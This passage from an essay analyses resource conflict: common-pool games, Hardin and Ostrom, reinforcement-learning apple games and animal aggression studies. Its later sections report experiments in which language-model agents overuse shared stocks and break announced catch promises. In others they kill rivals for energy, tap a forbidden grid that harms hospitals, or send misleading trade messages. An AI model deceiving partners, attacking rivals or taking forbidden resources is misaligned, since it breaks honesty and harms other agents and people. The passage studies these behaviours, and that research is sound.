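The same algebra works for any number of players n, as long as each has enough tokens. Together, the players then put 72n/(n + 1) tokens into the pool and get 4n/(n + 1)² of the possible gain.

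| Players | Tokens in the pool | Share of the possible gain that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 48 | 89% |
| 4 | 57.6 | 64% |
| 8 | 64 | 39.5% |
| 20 | 68.6 | 18% |
| 100 | 71.3 | 4% |

A single owner bears the full cost of every extra token and stops at 36. With more players, each bears a smaller part of the cost, and the total approaches 72, where the pool pays no better than the private option. H. Scott Gordon reached this conclusion about fisheries open to everyone in 1954, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount. A 1984 study of American oil fields by Libecap and Wiggins provides some evidence of the same pattern outside the laboratory. It found that firms drawing on the same pool of oil managed to cooperate only when there were fewer than five of them.

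As with the apple gatherers, it doesn't matter what the players want the money for. But the calculation does depend on all of them wanting more money and none of them caring how much the others get. A player who had no use for more than 60 units could stop early.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin made a similar argument about a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, while all the herders share the loss from the extra grazing. Each herder therefore has a reason to keep adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture. Hardin concluded that people can save such a resource only by giving up free access to it, for example by making it private property or accepting enforced rules.

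Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, questioned a related assumption, that people facing a strong temptation will keep their promises only if an outside authority makes them. The paper points out that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves, watched one another and punished those who broke the agreement. Hardin's arithmetic still holds, because an extra animal harms the other herders more than it harms its owner. But Hardin's herders never speak to each other, and many real users can change the rules that make overgrazing profitable.

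The experimenters could test this in the laboratory game by letting the same players talk in some rounds and keeping them silent in others. In the silent rounds, players invested more in the pool until returns fell, then pulled back, and began again once returns had recovered. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, notes that individual players did not make the choices that the symmetric equilibrium predicts. The groups still lost much of the possible gain, so the theory seems to predict the size of the loss better than it predicts individual choices.

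Players who could talk, agree on a plan and punish those who broke it came close to the best outcome for the group. According to the theory, talk alone should change nothing, since promising to put in 4.5 tokens does not make putting in 20 any less profitable. Ostrom and others later ran an experiment in which people moved figures around a screen to collect tokens from a renewable resource. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talking did more to preserve the resource than penalties did.

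People who can neither talk nor make rules often manage a renewable pool badly. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) had groups of four play online for 40 rounds. In each round, players received money from a common pool, kept as much as they liked and returned the rest, which then grew. Whatever one player kept therefore left less to grow for everyone. When players received equal shares regardless of what they had returned, all four were still active at the end in only 5 per cent of 40 groups. In another 40 groups, an AI system set the shares and temporarily gave less to players who had returned little. All four lasted to the end in 55 per cent of those groups. The pool and its growth rate were the same in both cases, so rivalry in use cannot explain the difference.

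### Language models at the lake

Researchers have since repeated these experiments with large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for 12 months. One scenario uses the lake described above, with its limit of 100 tons and monthly doubling. The others use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river. Each month the agents privately choose how much to take, learn what everyone took, and then talk. If fewer than 5 units remain, the resource collapses.

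The agents could have taken 10 tons each every month, or 120 tons each over the year, but most of the models did far worse. GPT-4o, the best of the 15, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, and most models never did. The weakest emptied the lake in the first month and ended with 20 tons each.

This looks more like a failure to plan than like rational selfishness, because the agents that emptied the lake were also worse off. When asked separately how much to take, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. When Piatti and colleagues gave agents a sentence stating how much the group could take before the resource would shrink, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The better models over-used the resource by 22 per cent more when they couldn't talk to each other.

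One variation is closer to the case of unrelated goals. After three months, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and instructed it to maximise its own profit without regard for the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Those models are now several generations old. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer ones on the same lake, but each agent now needs 7 tons a round, from its catch or savings, and drops out permanently if it falls short. Five agents need 35 tons in total, well below the 50 that the lake can replace. In the basic version, the agents can talk but cannot make binding rules. In a second version, they can write laws as short programs and adopt them by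 majority vote. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome, based on five runs per model in each version.

| Model | At least one agent left after 12 rounds | All 12 rounds completed and nobody starved | The same, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0% | 0% | 80% |
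| **Qwen 3.5 Flash** | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| **Qwen 3.5 122B** | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| **Mistral Small 4** | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The agents' mistakes have changed since 2024. In GPT-4o's runs, about one catch in nine was by itself more than the whole group could sustainably take. Rehm found that this now happens in barely 1 per cent of catches. When newer models exhaust the lake, it is usually because five moderate catches add up to too much. Mistral Large 3's agents never over-fished, but in every run some of them starved while there were still fish in the lake.

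The agents in the GPT-5.4 Mini runs shared the catch equally and took an average of 7 tons each, exactly what they needed. The lake could have supplied another 15 tons a month, but they had no use for it. The fish were rival but not scarce, like processor time on a server with idle processors.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested what happens when a stock cannot meet everyone's needs. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 managed households that produced some electricity by day and drew on a shared reserve at night. They were told to keep their own supply going and could not communicate. Together the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve, and the experimenters varied only how fast it refilled. When it could regain 11 or more per round, all three models kept it at least about half full. When it could regain at most 9.2, it was practically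 empty before the end of 29 of the 30 runs, usually between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. The households could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or storing more of their surplus in the reserve.

The same study compared these results with a calculation of what self-interested households would do. With a discount factor of 0.95, they would preserve the reserve at every refill rate tested. With 0.90, they would drain it at the two slower rates, much as the language models did. The calculation is approximate because it considers only households that follow the same rule in every round. Still, it suggests that a patient enough agent may preserve a stock out of self-interest alone, because draining it reduces the agent's own future supply. In the eight-player game, nothing carries over to the next round, so a selfish player has no reason to hold back.

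An agent has less reason to hold back if the others are likely to take whatever it leaves. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without communication, using the model Qwen3.5-35B. With ordinary prompting, the resource lasted for an average of 26.5 per cent of the 12 rounds, or about three rounds. They also tried three prompts that made the agents predict what the others would do, and the resource lasted for less than half of the rounds under each. They explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first, which would make this a race driven by fear. Their results only partly support this, since the resource lasted longer under two of these three prompts than with ordinary prompting. When the prompt instead had each agent work out a division of the resource and keep to its own share, the resource lasted for 85.2 per cent of the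 rounds.

More reasoning has not reliably solved the problem either. In the energy experiment, longer reasoning greatly reduced Gemini's shortfall but not the other two models'. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those who did not. Models built for reasoning contributed less and avoided paying to punish.

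Models can also mislead others about what they will take. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a game in which three agents announce their catches in advance and lose everything if they take more than nine fish in total. In one round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would take none, then took five after calculating that the lake could support it. In another, it announced two but took none in case the others might take more than they had reported, so breaking its promise left more fish for them.

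### A motive without a means

Players in the eight-player game can only put tokens into the pool, so any harm to the others is a side effect. The households and the agents in GovSim can also harm others only indirectly. In the apple game of Leibo and colleagues, however, agents can tag each other. Rivalry in use is enough to explain why agents take too much, but an attack also requires an action that directly affects the rival.

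Rivalry does give agents a motive to fight. In the equilibrium of the token game, each of n players gains 1296/(n + 1)² a round. That is 16 with eight players and 20.25 with seven, so a player who drove out one of the others would gain an extra 4.25 a round. The six bystanders would gain just as much without fighting, which gives every player a reason to leave the fighting to somebody else. With only two players, the winner's gain would rise from 144 to 324, and there would be no bystanders to share the benefit. By this calculation, rivalry in use gives agents much more reason to attack when there are few of them, although over-use is worse when there are many.

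Rehm's law-making version also gives the agents a means of removing rivals, because a majority can vote to expel a member. Rehm also ran it with lakes that shrank until they could no longer feed all five agents. Across all these lakes, about a fifth of the 2,171 proposed laws could remove somebody. When voters could see who would be removed, they passed only 1.6 per cent of such laws. In a separate test with a single law, they approved the removal 8.3 per cent of the time when the law named the victim and took effect at once, and 54.7 per cent when it would take effect later and the ballot named nobody. The agents' willingness to remove a rival thus varied greatly with how the vote was presented, even though the fish were equally rival throughout.

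## Scarcity: when there is too little for everyone

In Rehm's lake experiment, the agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini needed less fish than the lake could replace, so driving one out would have given the others nothing they could use. If the lake had replaced 25 tons a month instead of 50, the remaining agents would have had more food each time one left.

A resource is relatively scarce when the agents together could use more of it than there is. It is absolutely scarce when there is very little of it, regardless of how much anyone wants. David Hume's *Of Justice* describes countries where people own water but nobody owns land, because water is hard to find and there is more land than the inhabitants can use. If the population grew, land would become relatively scarce there without any change in the amount of land. Relative scarcity gives agents a reason to want their rivals gone, but absolute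 scarcity can weaken that reason by limiting what the winner gets.

A shortage can also be in the stock (the amount on hand) or in the flow (the rate at which it is replenished). In the energy experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the shortage was in the flow. In the two scarcest versions, the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours each night, but the reserve could regain at most 10 or 9.17, a shortfall of only 9 or 17 per cent. The refill figures imply that a full reserve held about 60 kilowatt-hours, enough for five nights without refilling, so a large stock could hide the shortage for a while. A shop that has sold out and expects a delivery tomorrow is short of stock but not of flow, so a customer who can wait has little reason to fight.

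### The Gathering experiment

Gathering, the apple game of Leibo and colleagues, isolates one kind of scarcity, in which a resource renews too slowly to meet demand. An apple grows back a fixed number of steps after an agent picks it, however many other apples are left. The agents therefore can't ruin the supply by over-harvesting, and any fighting is over who gets the apples that grow.

Two agents collect apples on a small grid. Each sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and at every step it can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. The beam travels in a straight line, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. An apple earns 1 point and a hit earns nothing, so an agent can benefit from firing only by having the apples to itself for a while.

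Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agents acted at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the highest estimate. Training lasted 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. They measured aggression as the number of times agents fired divided by the time both were in the game.

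Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a tagged rival stayed away for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed how often an agent fired, it nearly always increased it. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time "conflict-cost", but a longer removal harms the victim and benefits the attacker, who can gather apples without that rival for longer.

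In another experiment, more patient agents were generally more aggressive, but even they did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant. The apples grew back faster than a single agent could pick them, so an agent gained nothing by removing its rival.

The measure of aggression is rough because it counts shots that miss as well as shots that hit. Even late in training, agents took one action in ten at random, and firing was one of eight actions, so an agent that had learned no aggression would still have fired on about one training step in 80. This matters little when comparing environments, because random shots were equally likely in all of them.

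### When an attack pays

A simple inequality, which is an illustration and not part of the paper by Leibo and colleagues, can explain both results. Suppose that f apples grow per step and that one agent can pick at most c per step. While two agents share the apples equally, each gets the smaller of c and f/2. An agent on its own gets the smaller of c and f. If an attack takes k steps, during which the attacker picks nothing, and then removes the rival for T steps, it pays when

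T × [min(c, f) − min(c, f/2)] > k × min(c, f/2)

The left side is the number of extra apples the attacker gets while the rival is away, and the right side is the number it gives up while aiming and firing.

Let c be 1, k be 5 and T be 25. If one apple grows per step, an agent gets half an apple per step with the rival there and a whole one without it. By attacking, the agent gains 12.5 apples and loses 2.5, so it ends up with more. If 1.8 apples grow per step, the agent already gets 0.9 and can't pick more than 1. Attacking then gains it 2.5 apples and loses it 4.5, so it ends up with fewer. If two or more apples grow per step, the agent gains nothing by attacking.

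For these values, an attack is worthwhile at any supply below 1.67 apples per step. Between 1.67 and 2, apples are still scarce because the agents together could pick 2 per step, but the shortage is too small to justify an attack. Increasing the removal time from 25 steps to 100 raises the limit from 1.67 to 1.90, which fits the finding that longer removal made agents more aggressive. The inequality leaves out much, including missed shots and rivals that fire back.

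Abundance protects agents from each other only if there is a limit to what each can use, which in this model is the harvest limit c. Without that limit, an agent would always have a use for the rival's share, and attacking would be worthwhile at any level of supply as long as T was greater than k. In Gathering, the limit comes from how fast an agent can walk. For the film renderer on the shared server, it might come from the length of the film. A protein folder that wants to predict as many structures as possible might never have enough processors.

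Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on how much the rival takes, and agents with unrelated goals often need different amounts of the same thing. Suppose one apple grows per step and the rival wants only a tenth of it. Together the two agents could use 1.1 apples per step, so apples are scarce. But the first agent already gets 0.9, and removing the rival would gain it 2.5 apples over 25 steps and lose it 4.5. In Gathering, both agents want as many apples as they can pick, so attacks are more worthwhile than they would often be between agents with different needs.

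### Too little to fight over

An attack in Gathering takes only time, and an agent gives up little by spending time when there are few apples to pick. The attack yields a net gain however few apples there are. For example, if a tenth of an apple grows per step, an agent gives up a quarter of an apple by aiming for five steps and gains 1.25 apples from 25 steps alone.

Attacks often cause other losses that don't shrink with the supply, such as injuries, damaged equipment or spent energy. The last column of the table adds a fixed loss of 2 apples per attack.

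| Apples growing per step | Gained while the rival is away | Given up while attacking | Net gain | Net gain with the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −2 | −4 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | −5 | −7 |

With the fixed cost, an attack benefits the attacker only when between 0.2 and 1.53 apples grow per step. Below that range there is too little to gain, and above it the rival takes too few apples that the attacker could have used. The net gain is largest at 1 apple per step, which is exactly as much as one agent can use. A graph of conflict against abundance would therefore peak in the middle.

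### Fish and flies

Biologists predicted a similar hump for animals that guard their food. Guarding takes energy and time and exposes an animal to injury and predators. *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway* describes defence as worthwhile only between a lower and an upper threshold of resource density. According to *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, one reason for the lower threshold is that when food is sparse, an animal would have to guard too large an area to get enough of it. So fighting over sparse food may be less worthwhile partly because it is hard to keep others out.

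Most experiments have used too few levels of food to show both sides of the hump. Toobaie and Grant used six in *Effect of food abundance on aggressiveness and territory size*. They put 12 young rainbow trout at a time in an artificial stream less than two metres long and gave them between 0.62 and 20 per cent of their body weight in dry food per day. After a week, they watched each fish for 15 minutes and counted charges, chases and nips. They ran five trials at each food level.

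The fish in a stream made about 130 aggressive acts per 15 minutes when the daily ration was 5 per cent of body weight. They made about 45 at the lowest ration and at the two highest. At intermediate rations, 60 to 70 per cent of the fish attacked at least once, compared with about 40 per cent at the extremes.

The growth of the fish suggests why they fought less when food was plentiful. In each stream, one dominant fish guarded a large area just below the feeder. It grew faster than the others at every ration except the two highest, where the fish left some food uneaten and a good position no longer brought extra growth. Abundance reduced aggression by about two-thirds but didn't end it.

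Toobaie and Grant estimate that wild trout rarely get more than the 5 per cent ration, the level at which fighting peaked, so extra food in a natural stream would usually lead to more fighting. In Gathering, by contrast, aggression rose as apples became scarcer. This difference could arise because chasing another fish uses energy however little food there is, while firing a beam takes only one time step.

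Toobaie and Grant could not rule out another explanation, that fish at middling rations entered each other's territories more often and so gave the owners more intruders to chase. Grant, Girard and colleagues (2002), in *Influence of food abundance on competitive aggression in juvenile convict cichlids*, found evidence for both explanations in a different species. They varied the food 24-fold in one experiment and 64-fold in another, and aggression was highest at middling levels both times. At those levels the fish met more often, and a larger proportion of their meetings turned aggressive.

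Fruit flies also fight most over a moderate amount of food. In *How Food Controls Aggression in Drosophila*, pairs of males fought more as the food patch grew to 707 square millimetres, and less on larger patches, the largest of which was 2,376 square millimetres. But a larger patch also gives two flies more room to avoid each other and is harder to guard, so the decline may not be due to abundance alone.

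### Hume on moderate scarcity

Hume's account of property seems at first to describe the same hump, because he argues that rules of property are useful only between extreme abundance and extreme scarcity. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours, just as nobody claims to own the air. When most people will die however careful they are, the rules lose their force. Survivors of a shipwreck grab whatever will keep them afloat, and people starving in a besieged city take food wherever they find it.

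Hume argues that rules are most useful between abundance and extreme want, which is different from saying that fighting peaks there. His argument and the trout experiment both suggest that abundance removes most of the reason to fight. Under extreme want, however, Hume expects people to seize what they can, whereas the trout fought less. Hume also relied on imagined cases, while Toobaie and Grant counted the trout's attacks.

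The two may still be compatible, depending on what an agent gives up by attacking. Suppose a tenth of an apple grows per step and an agent needs two apples in the next 25 steps to survive. If it shares equally with one other agent, it gets 1.25 apples and dies. If it has the apples to itself, it gets 2.5 and lives. A risk of injury or later punishment might normally deter it as much as losing two apples would, but an agent that will otherwise starve has little to lose. However, if the attack uses two apples' worth of energy, the agent will starve even if it wins. Chasing uses up energy that a hungry trout is short of, while a drowning sailor gives up much less by grabbing a plank.

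Scarcity alone also doesn't cause conflict over goods that nobody can take. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume divides what people have into peace of mind, which nobody can take; bodily health and strength, which an attacker can destroy but not gain; and possessions. Only possessions can pass to someone else without losing their value, and there are too few of them to satisfy everyone. Hume therefore traces disputes over property to a combination of goods' "easy change" of hands, their scarcity compared with people's wants, and people's limited concern for strangers.

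### Language models that can take each other's energy

Some simulations remove Hume's distinction between bodies and possessions by letting agents take the energy that keeps others alive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. In the new version, agents live on a 30-by-30 grid and die if they run out of energy. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and a food source supplies 50. Agents can also send messages, share energy, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy.

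To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They also ran these trials with an extra sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, game prompt | Shared, standard prompt |
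|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models never attacked, although both agents were about to run out of energy. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results give this little support, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. According to the paper's text, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking under the standard prompt, but the figures show that it stopped under the game prompt instead.

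All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests each condition had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six with the game prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

The experiment does not show how attack rates change as food becomes scarcer. The only comparison is a larger simulation with food, in which up to 60 agents lived for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked there too, though GPT-4o did so only occasionally. Some of those agents had plenty of energy, including one whose example prompt lists 343 units and ten food sources in view. The two set-ups differ in the number of agents, their starting energy, their surroundings and the amount of food, so the higher attack rate in the two-agent trials may not be due to scarcity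 alone.

The trials without food also leave out most of what the apple inequality describes. There was no flow of food to compete for, and an agent could gain energy only from the other agent. The instructions include no energy cost for attacking. An agent that stayed still had about 20 steps to live, and killing its neighbour could add about 20 more. Without outside help, an attack could only postpone the attacker's death.

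The prompts may also have contributed to the attacks. Masumori and Ikegami didn't give the agents a goal of survival, but they told them that an agent without energy would die and that they could "attack and kill other agents" to take their energy. At every step, each agent also filled in a form with an optional line for naming a target. The learners in Gathering had to discover that removing a rival was useful, while these agents were given the idea. Masumori and Ikegami report that replacing "kill" with "eliminate", or leaving it out, made little difference. But those prompts still listed attacking as an option, so the results don't show whether the agents would have thought of it themselves.

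Many stories involve two starving characters, one of whom could kill the other, and a language model may continue such a story without having any particular goal. GPT-4o's lower attack rate under the game prompt and some models' refusal to attack under either prompt would fit this explanation. Masumori and Ikegami instead interpret the lower rate as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks under the standard prompt reflected a real survival instinct, and the results fit that interpretation too.

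### Taking without need

Other experiments with language models suggest that some agents take more than they need even when nothing is scarce. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of a model in a simulation where each agent used one unit of power per turn and had to survive for 13 turns. The agents could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, which supplied 10 units at a time. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that tapping the grid would harm people by taking power from hospitals and homes.

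In the richest of three versions, every agent started with enough power to survive without taking any. Four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B still tapped the grid an average of 19.7 times per run, for about 197 units, although the four together needed only 52 to survive the whole game. In the poorest version, the battery held enough for everyone if each agent drew 2.5 units, but the average rose to 31.3 taps.

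Scarcity therefore made these agents behave worse, but most of their taking had nothing to do with need. Five of the 11 models changed their use of the forbidden grid significantly as resources became scarcer. Some models hardly ever used it at any level of scarcity. The victims were people outside the game rather than competing agents, so these results concern how far models will go for a resource more than how they treat rivals.

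*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined messages between agents in a trading simulation. The odds that a message was misaligned, for example because it misstated something, were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock. When other AI models judged the messages, the ratios fell to 1.36 and 1.31, which could easily be due to chance. Agents that were short of goods may have lied to get more, or they may have been too busy to check their facts.

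A shortage did not always make agents do worse. *The Energy Society* (2026) had agents earn energy by doing jobs, and halved the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but all three small models lasted to the end. In the cooperative setting, two of the small models also earned more energy per unit spent, possibly because a shorter list made the good jobs easier to find.

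The effect of scarcity can also depend on what the agents are like. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) measured how often AI agents competing for a limited shared resource overloaded it. Using a mixture of models and letting them learn by reinforcement made overload more common when the resource was scarce, but brought it close to zero when the resource was abundant. This result concerns overuse rather than attacks.

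*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world closer to that of Masumori and Ikegami, in which language-model agents can give energy to their neighbours or take it from them. All agents start with the same energy and lifespan. In one run, the agent being11 had taken energy from being14 more than once by the third step, and announced that it was "observing results". Being14 took energy back and warned that it would defend itself, and being11 soon left to look for resources elsewhere. The first thefts came so early that they look more like experiments than responses to running low on energy.

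The food-rich version of this world spreads food fairly evenly over the grid, while the food-scarce version concentrates it in a few places. If agents fought more in one version, the cause could be either the amount of food or how easily a few agents could guard it.

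## Excludability: when others can be kept out

Food concentrated in one corner of a grid is easier to guard than the same amount spread across the whole grid. Excludability can reduce over-use but increase fighting. An agent that can keep the others out has a reason to look after the stock, because it will collect the later harvests itself. If only one agent can be the owner, though, agents may fight for that position.

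### What ownership is worth

Imagine a patch of six apples. An agent that takes one and leaves five can take another every ten steps for as long as it likes, while an agent that takes all six leaves nothing to regrow. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple ten steps away is worth 0.9044 of an apple now. If nobody else can enter, the slow harvest is therefore worth

1 + 0.9044 + 0.9044² + 0.9044³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9044) ≈ 10.5 apples

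and the agent would lose a good deal by stripping the patch for 6. Now suppose that in every ten steps there is a probability q that intruders strip it first. The value of the slow harvest becomes

1/(1 − 0.9044 × (1 − q))

which falls below 6 once q is more than about 8 per cent. Even a patient agent should then empty the patch at once, although it would have preserved it behind a locked gate.

The gate also changes the value of fighting. Suppose two agents reach the patch together. If neither can keep the other out for long, they can split the six apples and get 3 each. Fighting would give each an even chance of stripping the whole patch, which is also worth 3, so neither should fight if the fighting itself would bring it any losses. If the winner could keep the loser out for good, an even chance of winning would be worth 5.2. Each agent would then do better to fight than to split the apples,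 as long as its losses from the fighting itself were less than 2.2.

If both spent nearly that much, they would end up with about 6 apples' worth between them, no more than if they had stripped the patch. The fight can therefore use up everything ownership saves. Two agents that shared the slow harvest would get 5.2 apples each without fighting, but each would have to trust the other not to take the last five apples.

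The shared server has no stock that overuse could deplete. A program that reserved all the processors might reduce congestion, but it would not prevent any permanent loss of processor time. The case for exclusion is therefore weaker on a server than in a fishery, though the incentive to gain control of access is much the same.

### An apple commons with twelve agents

In Perolat and colleagues' study, twelve agents faced a similar choice. They collected apples on a grid and earned one point for each apple. Unlike in Gathering, an apple's regrowth rate depended on how many other apples remained within two squares.

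| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | No regrowth |
| **1 or 2** | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| **3 or 4** | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| **5 or more** | 0.1 | 10 steps |

An agent that picked the last apple in an isolated patch destroyed the patch for the rest of the episode. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, after which the game returned to its starting state.

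The agents learned in the same way as those in Gathering and could take the same actions, but a single hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps. Perolat and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which people can pay to fine one another. A fine lowers a person's score but doesn't stop them from harvesting.

They first put one agent alone on a small map, where it learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. The learning method could therefore produce restraint when an agent had the stock to itself. So what happened with twelve agents was probably not just a failure to plan, although that seems to have been the problem for many of the language models at the lake.

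### Plenty, collapse and recovery

The twelve agents went through three phases of training on a large open map. For about the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. At first the agents moved at random and picked up apples they came across. They gradually learned to head for areas with more apples, and they nearly stopped using the beam because it didn't benefit them.

From about episode 900, the agents had all become so good at finding and harvesting apples that the stock had no time to recover, and every agent ended up with fewer. At the worst point, the stock was gone about 500 steps into the episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as when its members had moved at random.

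The harvest began to recover at around episode 1,500, as the agents started to fight. At first they tagged one another when apples were very scarce, because removing a rival then meant getting an apple it would otherwise have taken. As training continued, they learned to tag when apples were more and more abundant. The total harvest rose slightly above its original level, while the number of agents in play at any time kept falling.

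Tagging raised the harvest because it reduced the number of harvesters. If every agent is tagged once for each 50 steps it spends in play, for example, it's away for a third of the time, and on average only eight of the twelve are picking apples. That leaves more apples unpicked, and apples regrow faster when there are more of them nearby. No agent had to intend this or care whether the stock survived. The result was modest, and after thousands of episodes of learning the group was only slightly better off than when it had wandered at random.

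Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the beam. The agents then often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode, and the time the apples lasted did not recover as it had with the beam. This is good evidence that tagging preserved the stock, but it doesn't show that the agents had to keep others out of particular places, because removing agents lowers the number of harvesters even if nobody guards anything. To separate the two effects, one could remove random agents for 25 steps at a time, as often as they tagged each other in the original game. If the apples lasted just as long, having fewer harvesters would be enough to explain the recovery.

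### One agent with a beam

Another version gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and drive the others out. It collected more apples than they did and generally kept a healthy stock inside its territory. The other eleven agents moved over a larger area and used up most of the apples in it.

The territory and the rest of the map had the same regrowth rule, and the armed agent was as self-interested as the others. It could leave apples to multiply because it would probably be the one to pick them. An unarmed agent that left an apple was likely to lose it to one of the other ten. This matches the simplified patch, where an agent should wait if intruders are unlikely and otherwise strip the patch.

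Agents in this version did not fight over who would be the owner, because the experimenters had armed only one of them. The study's Schelling diagrams plot each policy's payoff against the number of agents using it. They show that when all twelve agents had beams, by late in training tagging gave an agent a higher payoff than not tagging, however many others tagged. Arming one agent therefore shows how exclusion can protect a stock, but leaves out most of the effort agents might put into becoming the owner.

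### Walls and entrances

Perolat and colleagues varied excludability directly by giving all twelve agents beams again and changing the walls. Three of their maps had the same number of apples in the same places, divided into four regions. Each region had one entrance in the first map and three in the second, and the third map had no interior walls. An agent could guard a region with one entrance by watching a single gap, but with three entrances it could be facing the wrong way when another agent came in.

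Apples were divided less equally on maps where agents could more easily keep others out. The study measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent collects the same number and approaches 1 when one agent collects everything. On the maps with several entrances or no walls, an agent that did well early in training gained no lasting lead. On the map where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to hold a region took a large share of the apples for a long time, though the others eventually caught up.

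A fourth map also had single entrances, but the apples in its top left region were closer together and so grew back faster. On this map the other agents never caught up with the early leader, probably because there was only one rich region, whereas an agent that learned late on the equal map could still find a region as good as the leader's.

If so, the places agents can own may themselves be scarce. There were four regions for twelve agents, so if each region had one owner, eight agents would be left out, even on the equal map. Suppose an ordinary region yields 100 apples an episode, and an agent without a region gets 20. An agent without a region could gain 80 by taking one, but the owner of an ordinary region would gain nothing by swapping it for another. If one region yields 200, the other three owners also have a reason to attack.

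However, the study compares the maps by how equally the agents shared the apples, not by how often they tagged each other, so it doesn't show that easier exclusion caused more fighting. Easier exclusion might even reduce fighting once a region has an owner, because an agent that nearly always gets hit in the corridor has little reason to keep walking into it. Where nobody can hold a region for long, there's less to win. Fighting might therefore be most common while agents are still competing to become owners, or where a region is worth holding but its owner can barely defend it.

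### When guarding pays

In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), the biologist Jerram Brown argued that territorial behaviour depends on two conditions. There must be competition for a resource, by which Brown means that it is relatively scarce. The resource must also be economically defendable, meaning that an animal gains more by defending it than it loses in time, energy, missed opportunities and risk of injury.

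Brandt's cormorant, a seabird of the Pacific coast of North America, defends its nest and a strip of bare ground a few feet wide. Good nesting places are often scarce, and a bird can keep others out of one. The cormorant gets all its food from the sea, where defending a feeding area would be impractical or impossible. Brown points out that no amount of competition for fish could make a feeding territory there worthwhile.

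A male sage grouse could physically keep others away from food, but during the breeding season there is enough for all the birds, so the effort would be wasted. Males instead fight for position on a communal display ground, where females come to choose a mate. In one study that Brown cites, dominant males accounted for 74 per cent of 174 observed matings.

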